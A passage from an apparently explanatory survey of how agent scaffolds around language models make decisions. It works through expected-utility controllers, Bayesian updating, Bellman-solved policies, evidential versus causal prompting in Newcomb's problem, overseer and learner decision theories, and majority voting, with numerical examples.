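GPT-4's accuracy depended little on the forecast probabilities. When Liu and colleagues replaced the forecast with one that made every value equally likely, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% in a run with 16 samples per action. Claude 3 lost more, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%. For GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare outcomes in specific states, which it did not do well when asked for a decision directly.

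The fitted utilities raise a separate problem, because a ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much. Suppose one option pays $100 with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise, while another pays $10 for certain. The first is worth $45 on average. If the fit assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $10 and $100, the gamble averages 0.9 and the certain $10 scores 1, so the code takes the $10. Bradley–Terry can recover some of the spacing between utilities when the model ranks close outcomes inconsistently, but a perfectly consistent ranking gives only their order.

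### Beliefs that change with evidence

DeLLMa makes a single decision from fixed information. An agent can usually gather more first, and Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the scaffold should use Bayesian decision theory to decide when to do so. They apply this to the control layer, the part of the scaffold that chooses which model or tool to call next and when to stop. They argue that this layer should keep probabilities for the few unknown facts that matter, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

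They give several reasons for not requiring the same of the model. A fully Bayesian model would average its predictions over a probability distribution on its own weights, which is prohibitively expensive. Its probabilities for the next word also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can be unsure how to phrase an answer but sure of what the answer is, or choose its words confidently while the fact that matters to the decision remains uncertain. Tests of pretrained models have also found predictions that break conditions implied by Bayesian updating. The control layer avoids these problems by treating whatever a model writes as evidence. If r(y) is the current probability that the unknown fact has the value y, and a model sends message z, the updated probability is

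r_new(y) ∝ r(y) × p(z | y)^α

Here p(z | y) is how often that message appears when y is true, which developers can estimate from past cases. The exponent α is lower for less reliable sources, so their messages change the belief less.

In the refund example, suppose the scaffold can pay 5 to have another model inspect the receipt. In past cases this model answered "genuine" for 90% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones. With α = 1, an answer of "genuine" raises the probability of a valid claim from 0.7 to 0.913, and a refund then has an expected cost of 17.4. An answer of "doubtful" lowers the probability to 0.226, and the cheapest action is to escalate for 80. The model answers "genuine" 69% of the time, so the expected cost after an inspection is

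0.69 × 17.4 + 0.31 × 80 = 36.8

Adding the fee gives 41.8, which is less than the 60 for an immediate refund. The controller therefore orders the inspection, and would do so at any fee below 23.2.

This calculation can go wrong when evidence is repeated. If the scaffold asks the same model again and gets a second "doubtful", treating the answers as independent lowers the probability to 0.035, and the code refuses the claim. But if the second answer only repeats the first call's mistake or insight, the true probability is still 0.226, and refusing costs 90 on average, more than escalating. Setting α to 0.5 discounts each answer and gives 0.226 again. Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend such discounts, along with regular recalibration against real outcomes and escalation when the evidence is fragile.

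They report no experiments and present their examples as starting points rather than finished algorithms. They concede that there is limited evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities makes ordinary prompting worse, especially in short or low-stakes tasks. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can choose well without storing beliefs. The argument establishes that a system can follow an expected-utility rule even if its language model doesn't, but experiments would be needed to show whether such a system performs better.

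*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) provides some evidence on that question. It distinguishes between leaving a model to imitate a learning algorithm and having models carry out the individual steps of a known one. Its scaffold follows posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible hypothesis from its beliefs, acts as if it were true for a whole episode and then updates those beliefs. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a guess at the hidden word. One model call draws the hypothesis, others choose the moves, and another updates a written summary of what the agent knows.

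This system did considerably better than several earlier agent designs on language tasks that required exploration. In an environment with random transitions, it matched the classic algorithm when it used o1-mini but not when it used the weaker GPT-4o, and its performance got worse as the environment grew.

Posterior sampling also differs from choosing the action with the best expected value. On the refund claim, it would refund 70% of the time and refuse 30% of the time, at an expected cost of 126. It would never escalate, because escalation is not the best action under either hypothesis. The rule suits an agent that faces the same unknown environment repeatedly and learns from each attempt.

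### Decisions solved in advance

The controllers above call a model whenever they need an estimate. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) proposes doing most of that work once for jobs in which the same situations recur. Its main example is telephone support in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language models play customers with faulty phones.

Rules such as text patterns first reduce each past conversation to a state, which records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that blocks a repair and the next check to make. The code then counts outcomes. For instance, roaming was off in 750 of the 1,013 training cases about picture messages, a probability of 0.74. Each move also has a cost, here the number of customer turns it takes. A standard algorithm solves the resulting decision process, whose solution satisfies Bellman's equation:

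V(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) × V(x′) ]

V(x) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x. It equals the cost of the best next move plus the average of V over the states x′ that may follow. For example, in the refund claim with an inspection, the lowest expected cost among the four options is min(60, 280, 80, 5 + 36.8) = 41.8.

The solution runs as a controller around the model. If the state determines what to send, the code sends a template or a tool call without using the model. Otherwise the model writes the reply, and the controller uses it to update the state. If the reply would hand the customer to a human too early, the controller blocks it and prompts the model again, up to three times. Vatsa and Eiers call the combination a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

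With the final controller, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 109 of 114 telecom tasks (96%), compared with 33 (29%) on its own, and made 93% fewer calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 on its own and 112 with the controller, and its calls per conversation fell from 16.9 to 0.25. Another experiment, on an earlier set of 114 tasks, compared executing the solution with writing it into Qwen's prompt.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
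|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen, solved order of checks in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen, order and exact wording in the prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with thinking on, order in the prompt | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller, Qwen for the remaining turns | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller, Qwen with thinking on for the remaining turns | 112 | 0.76 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |

Executing the policy in code was clearly more accurate than giving Qwen only the order of checks. The gap almost closed when the prompt contained every message or Qwen was allowed to think, but those versions saved no calls because the model still had to make a decision every turn. In a separate experiment on software issues, a controller could only suggest when to stop, and the coding agent followed 6.5% of its suggestions.

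Most of the telecom gain came from making every relevant check and not giving up early, and little came from better optimisation. The controller solved 97 tasks with the checks in random order, 102 in the optimised order and 103 in the order of the benchmark's own troubleshooting guide. The decision rule mattered more for ordering stock, where it accounted for about half of the improvement over a published operations-research rule. For sorting failed software tests, the controller cost $14.16 per failure and a simple rule, which reran the test once and then escalated, cost $13.23, but the difference was not statistically significant.

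Vatsa and Eiers used a simulated coding task to isolate the choice of moves. The task has 46 reachable states and known probabilities, so they could calculate the expected time of any policy exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the probabilities from a one-page description, and a solver used those estimates to choose the moves.

| Who chooses | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver, with the model's estimated probabilities | 29.94 |
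| Solver, with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Model, quick judgment | 32.96 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Controller that knows the hidden state | 18.82 |

The model's estimates were good enough to produce an optimal policy over the observed states, yet its own choices took 8–10% longer. Most of the remaining loss comes from information that no available move could reveal, which is why the controller that knows the hidden state is so much faster. The experiment has limits. Claude wrote the simulated world and its probabilities, which may have made them easier for another Claude model to estimate. The reasoned choices came from the older Claude Opus 5, and the states were designed to contain everything a good decision needed.

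The telecom results come from one task generator with 19 types of fault, and most of them rest on a single attempt per task. Real customers may vary more than simulated ones. An AI coding agent wrote the controllers under the researchers' direction. Controllers for two retail benchmarks did not improve performance.

### Wrong inputs

Code that calculates expected value correctly can still lead to a bad decision if the estimates it uses are wrong. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models explicit utilities and uses tasks with known correct probabilities to measure where a decision loses value.

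Errors in probability matter only when they change the action. If the refund claim is really 95% likely to be valid, the error in the 0.7 estimate does no harm, because the code refunds either way. If the true figure is 50%, a refund costs 100 on average and escalation would have saved 20. Vatsa and Eiers met the same problem with failed software tests at Mozilla. Undoing a code change was worthwhile only if the change was at least 75% likely to have caused the failure, but their uncalibrated controller was right 72% of the time in the validation cases where it was most confident. Calibration reduced the controller's cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure.

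Treating the most likely hidden state as certain is much worse. In the simulated coding task, a controller that did this took 238.8 minutes because it got stuck in loops. A model's stated probabilities can also leave out information that its choices reflect, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found for medical diagnoses.

Costs can be just as unstable when a model supplies them. Suppose three calls estimate the cost of a wrong refund at 150, 200 and 300. The expected cost of refunding is then 45, 60 or 90, so the system refunds on the first two estimates and escalates on the third. *DecisionFlow* (2025), a later system that also infers utilities from text, had this weakness. Some of its answers were very sensitive to the values assigned, even when the reasoning steps made sense. Liu and colleagues found that their models' preferences agreed with their own 65–70% of the time,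 while the human annotators agreed with one another 77.5% of the time. Averaging the three refund estimates gives a cost of about 217 and a stable decision to refund, but it can't correct a bias that all the estimates share. Papamarkou and colleagues would treat the costs as uncertain quantities too, and update them from feedback.

A missing state is harder to notice because nothing in the table looks wrong. Suppose one in ten invalid claims comes from an organised fraud ring, and paying the ring costs 2,000 because it returns with more claims. The expected cost of refunding is then

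0.27 × 200 + 0.03 × 2,000 = 114

and the system should escalate, but code with only "valid" and "invalid" still calculates 60. *DecisionFlow* also traced errors to incomplete information and to filtering that removed essential context before the calculation began. Vatsa and Eiers offer a partial check. Their last 179 training conversations added no new state, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.7% of similar conversations will reach one. That bound covers only the distinctions their rules record, and it lapses if the mix of customers changes. The policy itself could cause such a change, since people who learn which claims the code refunds may send more invalid ones.

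A solver also can't choose a move that nobody has listed, which is true of any method that picks from a fixed list. Partly for this reason, Vatsa and Eiers keep the language model in the system. When the model handles an unfamiliar state in a new way that works, developers can add that move to the next version of the controller.

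## Whether the scores are evidential or causal

The line of code that takes the maximum is compatible with both evidential and causal decision theory, which differ only in the probabilities used to compute the scores. In a scaffold like the refund controller, the model supplies those probabilities by answering a question written into the code, so rewording that question can change the system's decision theory.

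### Three ways to ask for a probability

Take Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs as before and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. The code holds the four possible payoffs, each pair listing the payoff when the opaque box is full and when it is empty, and computes a score from them:

    payoff = {"take one box": (1_000_000, 0),
              "take both boxes": (1_001_000, 1_000)}

    def score(action, p_full):
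        full, empty = payoff[action]
        return p_full * full + (1 - p_full) * empty

The system runs the action with the higher score. The code still needs `p_full`, the probability that the opaque box is full, and can prompt the model for it in at least three ways.

The shared question mentions no action, and the code uses the one answer for both:

> A predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. How likely is it that the box is full?

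DeLLMa, by Liu and colleagues, works like this because it forecasts the states from the background text alone. If the model's forecast is 0.5, the scores are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and the system takes both. Any other forecast leads to the same choice, provided the code queries the model once and uses the result for both actions. If it queried the model separately for each action and got 0.51 for one box and 0.50 for both, the scores would be 510,000 and 501,000, and sampling noise alone would make the system take one box.

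The news question goes to the model once for each action:

> You learn that this system has chosen to {action}, and you learn nothing else. How likely is it that the opaque box is full?

A model that bases its estimates on the predictor's record puts the probability that the million is there at 0.9 if the system takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. The scores are then 900,000 and 101,000, so the system takes one box.

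The procedure question also goes to the model once for each action:

> Suppose the decision procedure made up of this model, these prompts and this code returns "{action}" wherever anyone runs it or accurately simulates it. Hold fixed every fact that does not depend on the procedure's output. How likely is it that the opaque box is full?

The predictor guesses well because it models the procedure, so the answers are again 0.9 and 0.1, and functional and evidential scores agree. The scores differ in the toxoplasmosis problem, where "the agent has the parasite and is ill" replaces "the opaque box is full". With the earlier illness rates, the answer to the news question is 20% for petting the kitten and 5% for refraining. The answer to the procedure question is 10% for both, because no parasite computes or simulates the procedure.

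| Question | Box full, if one box / if both | Ill, if pet / if refrain | Actions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.10 | both boxes; pet |
| News | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.20 / 0.05 | one box; refrain |
| Procedure | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.10 / 0.10 | one box; pet |

A real model may not give the answers each theory calls for. It might read the news question, reason that the boxes are already packed, and answer 0.5 both times. The system would then take both boxes, even though its prompt was evidential. Developers can notice this if they log the answers, but they couldn't if the scorer returned only one number per action.

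The wording of the prompt matters for that kind of scorer too. "How much money would you expect an agent to have, given the news that it took both boxes?" is a request for an evidential score, and "Whatever is already in the boxes, how much money would taking both of them bring?" is a request for a causal one. "Rate this action from 0 to 10" specifies neither, so the kind of score depends on the weights.

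With transparent boxes, even the procedure question is not enough. The prompt now reports that the large box is full, so the model answers 1 for either action and the system takes both boxes. To act as functional decision theory recommends, the code has to score whole policies (rules that assign an action to each possible observation) and ask about the boxes before anyone has looked inside. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this policy selection and discusses it alongside logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a fixed computation had a different output. The procedure question asks for a logical counterfactual. The paper presents both ideas as promising paths for research, so a scaffold that includes the question relies on the model's intuition because no worked-out method exists.

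### How the list of states changes the answer

A shared forecast gives causal scores only if the states are facts that the action cannot affect. Suppose the code divides the possibilities into "the predictor guessed right" and "the predictor guessed wrong", with a shared probability of 0.9 for the former. The scores are

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

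and the system takes one box. The code has asked for one forecast and applied it to both actions, as before, yet the scores are the evidential ones. A causal theorist would object to the states, since the guess is already fixed and the agent's choice settles whether it turns out right. In DeLLMa the language model names the unknown factors itself, so the system's answer to Newcomb's problem could depend on whether the model wrote "contents of the box" or "accuracy of the predictor". Liu and colleagues' farming problems don't raise the difficulty, because one farmer's choice of fruit neither moves the year's prices nor reveals much about them.

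Ordinary problems do contain states that the action affects. Suppose the customer-service system has to forecast whether a customer will leave the company. Customers leave 10% of the time after a refund and 50% of the time after a refusal, and the overall rate is 20%. If the system uses the 20% forecast for both actions, refusing would seem to lose no more customers than refunding. Asking for a separate forecast given each action would correct this, but that is the news question, so the forecasts would reflect both what a refusal causes and what it is evidence of. If the system mostly refuses customers who were already angry, some of the 50% would have left anyway.

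A causal scaffold therefore needs two questions. The code asks once about the hidden facts h that the action cannot change, and then, for each action and each h, about the outcomes o:

score(a) = Σ P(h) × Σ P(o | h, a) × U(o)

Replacing P(h) with P(h | a) makes the score evidential. An engineer could make that change by adding "given that we refuse" to the first of the two prompts, perhaps intending only to give the model more context.

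### What the predictor knows

The news question has no fixed answer even for a perfectly evidential scorer. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, separates an agent's epistemic system, which estimates probabilities, from its decision system, which acts. The scorer and the selection rule are a natural example of this separation. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor calculates a probability ω that the agent will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability.

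Suppose the scorer assigns a 50% probability to the system taking one box. If the predictor has no information that the scorer lacks, ω is 0.5 whatever the system does. The evidential scores are then 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, so the system takes both.

Suppose the predictor has extra data that move ω to 0.55 or 0.45, each equally likely. If the system takes one box, ω was probably the higher figure, and the box is full with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. If it takes both, the probability is 0.495. Taking one box then scores 505,000 and taking both scores 496,000, so one box is better. With weaker data, which move ω only to 0.51 or 0.49, the scores are 500,200 and 500,800, so taking both is better again. An evidential prompt should therefore describe what the predictor can see, because otherwise the model has to guess, and its action depends on that guess.

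Hoang also proves that no decision system can always choose what its epistemic system, the scorer, rates best. The proof uses n boxes and a predictor who knows the scorer's probabilities. The predictor puts the prize in the first box that the scorer thinks the system has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. The scorer must then assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, or 90% for ten boxes, to the system choosing a worse box. The proof requires the scorer to be uncertain about what the system will choose. If the scorer were certain, the alternatives would have probability zero, and an expected value given an event of probability zero is undefined.

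### When the scorer and the chooser follow different theories

In best-of-N, the selection rule compares scores that have already been computed, so it needs no beliefs and has no decision theory. Other systems contain two parts that could each follow a decision theory. A language model may learn to write replies that a reward model will score highly, or a controller may choose the action that it expects people to rate well. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which part's theory determines the system's choices. He builds on Paul Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, which chooses whatever will earn the highest score from an overseer.

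His causal model has these parts:

- A is the action.
- H is the history of the world, part of which may influence the action and part of which the action may influence.
- O is whatever the overseer observes of H.
- E is information that only the overseer has about how to work out the reward.
- R is the reward, which estimates the utility U of the history.

An evidential overseer sets the reward to E[U | e, a, o], and a causal overseer sets it to E[U | e, do(a), o]. The agent picks the action with the highest E[R | a] if it is evidential, or the highest E[R | do(a)] if it is causal.

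Once the agent has taken both boxes, an overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees that it probably got only $1,000, so the ordinary conditional expectation is the more accurate estimate of what happened. But an agent that anticipates rewards based on that estimate will take one box, which she considers a mistake. She must either report a figure she does not believe or encourage a choice she thinks is wrong. Oesterheld calls an overseer causal if she reports the figure she does not believe.

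The answer to his question depends on whether the overseer sees the payoff. If she counts the money before giving the reward, she learns nothing more from the action. The evidential and causal formulas then give the same number, so her decision theory has no effect on the reward. If the payoff stays hidden, because someone secretly invests it for the agent's benefit, she can judge only by the action, and the agent knows in advance what reward each action will bring. With an evidential overseer, the rewards are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, since doing so causes the larger reward.

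| Overseer sees | Agent | Overseer | Whole system | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Causal | Evidential | Causal | Both boxes |
| Payoff | Causal | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |
| Payoff | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
| Payoff | Evidential | Causal | Evidential | One box |
| Action only | Causal | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
| Action only | Causal | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |
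| Action only | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
| Action only | Evidential | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |

The proofs rest on the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect further evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. Take an evidential agent and a causal overseer who sees the payoff. The agent's estimate of its reward is

E[R | a] = Σ P(e, o | a) × E[U | e, do(a), o]

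Given the observed payoff, do(a) and a make the same difference to U, which is none. The second factor therefore equals E[U | e, a, o], and averaging over e and o leaves

E[R | a] = E[U | a]

The overseer's do operator has dropped out, so the system as a whole is evidential. For a causal agent with an evidential overseer, the same steps with P(e, o | do(a)) as the first factor lead to E[U | do(a)], which is causal.

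When the overseer sees only the action, there is no o, and the same evidential agent with the same causal overseer computes

E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) × E[U | do(a), e]

The action carries no information about e, so P(e | a) = P(e) = P(e | do(a)). Averaging over e therefore gives E[U | do(a)], and the overseer's decision theory determines the choice. The reward depends directly on the action and on e, and nothing else links the action to the reward, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. A causal agent therefore behaves as an evidential one would.

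Scaffolds that score actions before taking them are like the overseer who sees only the action. A best-of-N scorer rates candidates before any is carried out, and a reward model used in training rates the text of a reply without information about its consequences. In both cases, the scorer's decision theory determines the choice. Controllers that keep a record of results are like the overseer who sees the payoff, and their choices follow the decision theory built into the way they choose.

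Oesterheld proves results only for the two extremes, and many systems fall between them. Newcomb's problem suggests how these might behave. Suppose the overseer sees the payoff in a random share s of cases and otherwise judges by the action. If the agent is evidential and the overseer is causal and puts the chance of a full box at 0.5, the agent expects one box to score 799,000 more than two when the payoff is seen and 1,000 less when it is not. It therefore takes one box if s exceeds 1 in 800. If instead the agent is causal and the overseer evidential, the agent takes both boxes only if s exceeds 799 in 800. With stakes this lopsided, one evidential part is enough to make the system take one box for almost any s.

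Oesterheld suggests that if designers want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, they should have her assign the reward before she observes anything new about the world. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the action and the results, the designers have to give the overseer and the agent the same decision theory.

The theorem covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of its situation, with an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. It also leaves out dependence without causation, such as the link between two copies of one program. Oesterheld suggests restoring it by adding a node to the causal graph that represents the shared algorithm's output, as a common cause of what each copy does. His proofs carry over to such a graph. Code that stored this graph and intervened on that node would be a version of the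 procedure question in which a person, rather than the model, had decided which parts of the world depend on the procedure.

### Controllers that learn from results

Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) answer this for value-based learners, a common family of these algorithms. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries others. A simple example is a scaffold that logs the average result of refunds, vouchers and escalations and favours the best.

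Their setting differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because rewards can depend on the learner's policy (its probability of taking each action) as well as on the action it takes. In their example, a self-driving car tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose and treat it the same either way, so it does better on the days it drives carefully. Once a whole fleet always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they cut in front of the cars, and careful driving loses some of its advantage.

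In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, and the transparent box always holds 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes scores 5 more than taking one at every p, the probability that the learner takes one box. A learner that starts with p = 0.9 records an average of 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it shifts towards taking both. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better. The policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. Always taking one box would earn 10, but the learner ends up with 5.

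Bell and colleagues prove a more general result. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to take only the actions it rates highest, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that it has that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes every time. The condition resembles ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory that is often stated in causal terms. Nobody gave the learner a causal graph, but it comes to choose causally because its estimates compare actions while the policy, and therefore the prediction, stays the same.

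The proof requires the learner to keep trying alternatives. If it stops, the only requirement on the policy it settles on is that the actions the policy takes do equally well, and any policy that always takes the same action meets that requirement. A controller that started by taking one box and never tried taking both could keep taking one box forever.

The predictor's abilities matter as much as the learning rule. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. At 90% accuracy with their payoffs, taking one box averages 9 and taking both averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the learner takes one box. For a scaffold, the result could depend on whether the predictor has the random seed. A predictor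 with the code, the weights and the seed can reproduce each sampled reply, so a controller facing it would learn to take one box. Without the seed, the predictor can only estimate how often each reply occurs, and the same controller would learn to take both. Bell and colleagues think the second situation is more realistic for AI.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for rare experiments can't adopt that policy, so it never converges. Softmax learners, which choose higher-rated actions more often and become less random over time, can choose actions in such proportions. In a variant where the ratifiable policy is to choose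 Aleppo two times in three, simulated softmax learners reliably found it if their randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. When a softmax learner comes close to that policy, the rewards tend to push it away, and they prove that it almost surely never settles on any policy.

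Learners that assign values to whole policies, by contrast, come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, according to earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues. An engineering team can select a policy in the same way without a learning algorithm. Suppose that for a month it runs a version of a scaffold that always takes one box, then switches to a version that always takes both, and the predictor adjusts to each. The first version averages 10 and the second 5, so the team keeps the first. A controller inside either version that compared single actions would have moved towards taking both boxes.

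The theorems cover simple learners that store or approximate a value for each action. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, for later work.

### Predictions for actions never taken

The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* claims that a simple scaffold is enough to produce evidential agents. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is trained on records of states, actions and rewards, where the reward entry includes the total still expected. At run time, the code has the transformer predict the total reward after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The post says this perfectly matches the definition of evidential decision theory and concludes that such agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with copies of themselves.

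In his reply to the post, Caspar Oesterheld, who proved the theorem about overseers, accepts that choosing the action with the highest predicted utility given that action looks evidential. He compares it to his own case of an evidential overseer who judges by actions. He has doubts about where the predictions come from. The post relies on two papers, neither of which considers a problem where evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

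His first worry is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its predictor correctly predicts $5 from taking the five but wrongly predicts nothing from taking the ten. The agent takes the five and receives $5, so the only prediction it tests is correct. Because it never takes the ten, it never gets the evidence that would expose the error.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that even an idealised reasoner can fall into this trap. A logical inductor (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016, *Logical Induction*) assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and improves those probabilities over time. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements. In Garrabrant's example, a trader with most of the money bets that the ten-dollar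 bill is worthless if taken. These bets lead the agent to keep taking the five, and they are void unless it takes the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat them every round.

The same mistake could be harder to notice in a scaffold. Suppose each refund claim in a group is 50% likely to be valid, so refunding it costs 100 on average, while escalating it costs 80. If the scorer wrongly expects escalation to cost 150, the system refunds every claim. The logs then show an average cost of 100 per refund, as forecast, with no sign that escalating would have saved an average of 20 per claim.

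The standard remedy is to take every action occasionally at random, so that the predictor has data on all of them. Oesterheld thinks this is how one of the post's papers got good results. Random exploration can cause harm if any of the actions are dangerous.

In Newcomb-like problems, random trials also change what the predictor learns. Garrabrant describes an evidential agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent trying to imitate it. The agent starts by cooperating and occasionally defects at random. The opponent cannot foresee the random defections, so it cooperates on those rounds and the agent does well by defecting. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it. The news question is how the world tends to be when the system takes an action. If the system takes the action only as an experiment, the data come only from cases where the predictor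 did not foresee it. Oesterheld cites Bell and colleagues to make the same point, that training on randomised actions tends to produce fairly causal behaviour even when the code maximises a conditional expectation.

The post also mentions a faster method, used in decision transformers, in which the code specifies a high reward and the model produces an action that would typically go with it. This is a different rule from maximising expected utility, and in Newcomb's problem the choice depends on the reward specified. Suppose half of the recorded players took one box and the predictor was right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the players who won at least $1,000,000 took one box, but everyone who won exactly $1,001,000 took both. A scaffold that specifies the highest reward on record would therefore take both boxes, with expected winnings of $101,000. The post notes that such a model can get confused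 when the code specifies a reward it can't achieve.

### Predictors trained on better-informed people

Oesterheld's other worry is about logs left by people who knew more than the system does. Suppose the customer-service model learned from the decisions of staff who could see the warehouse records. Of every 100 claims, 70 were valid and 30 were not, and the records proved 15 of the invalid ones false. Staff refused those 15 and refunded the other 85. In the logs, refusals never cost anything, while refunds cost 15/85 × 200, or about 35, on average, because 15 of the 85 refunded claims were invalid.

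A system without access to the warehouse records scores each action by what usually happens after it. This gives an expected cost of 0 for refusing and 35 for refunding, so the system refuses every claim. Refusing at random actually has an expected cost of 0.7 × 400 = 280, against 60 for refunding. The model's conditional expectations are accurate for the staff but wrong for this system, whose refusals aren't based on the staff's knowledge.

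Oesterheld sees this as a mismatch between training and use, and the repair follows from that. Let X be the fact that the experts knew, here whether the warehouse records disprove the claim. The logs contain P(X | A), because the experts let X guide their action A. A system that cannot see X needs the same probabilities for X whatever it does, so it should use

P′(X, U | A) = P(X) × P(U | A, X)

In the refund example, the records disprove 15% of claims whichever action the system takes. A refund costs 200 on a disproved claim and about 35 on any other, for an average of 60. A refusal costs nothing on a disproved claim and about 329 on any other, for an average of 280, so the system refunds. Staff never refunded a disproved claim or refused any other, so the logs cannot supply the costs of those two actions, which have to come from another source, such as the company's table.

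The formula gives the same result as Pearl's do operator on a graph in which X influences both the action and the utility. One of the post's two papers used that operator, and the post concluded that the method, combined with the loop over actions, would produce a causal agent. Oesterheld disagrees. An evidential agent that knows it can't see X would make the same correction, because its action is independent of X. The do operator is a convenient way to describe the new situation, and using it here doesn't commit anyone to causal decision theory in problems where the link between action and world remains after training.

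He compares the mistake to that of a person who notices that sick people go to the doctor and healthy people don't, and so stays home without checking their own symptoms, to gain evidence of being healthy. The tickle defence handles this case easily. The pattern comes from people who acted on their symptoms, so it gives no evidence about someone who ignores them. Anyone who uses population figures for toxoplasmosis in the news question should likewise ask whether they apply to a software agent, since the figures describe people whose infection influenced their fondness for cats.

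The paper also offers this as an explanation for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. A model learned to continue text written by people who knew their subject, and at run time it continues its own text as if a knowledgeable person had written it. Oesterheld finds the idea interesting but wants more evidence than the paper gives. If the explanation is right, a scorer could overrate a confident argument written by its own model for the same reason.

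His correction still requires someone to know what causes what. Logs in which refunds go with satisfied customers are equally consistent with refunds pleasing people and with staff giving refunds to customers who were already easy to please. The scores should keep the correlation in the first case but not in the second. Oesterheld points out that the paper assumes all the causal relationships from the start, and he concludes that neither paper shows anything new about how to build an evidential or a causal agent.

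## Majority vote among samples

Best-of-N and expected-value code both need a number for each action. A vote needs none, because the scaffold calls the model N times with the same prompt and returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the method its usual name, self-consistency. Each reply contains some reasoning and then an answer. The code extracts the answer, ignores the reasoning and counts:

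    answers = [parse(model(prompt)) for i in range(N)]
    return Counter(answers).most_common(1)[0][0]

People usually call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard explanation that the probability of a correct vote approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, if each independent sample is right more than half the time. The right answer can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are all different.

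Code can check whether two numbers are equal more easily than whether two actions are the same, and Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fixed set of answers. Suppose four of ten customer-service replies propose a voucher, three a full refund and three a partial refund. The voucher wins if the code treats the two refunds as different actions. If the code groups them, a refund wins by six votes to four, but the code must then choose between two refunds with three votes each. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that every such rule needs a declared way to break ties. The Python above returns whichever tied answer came first, a tie-breaking rule that is easy to miss.

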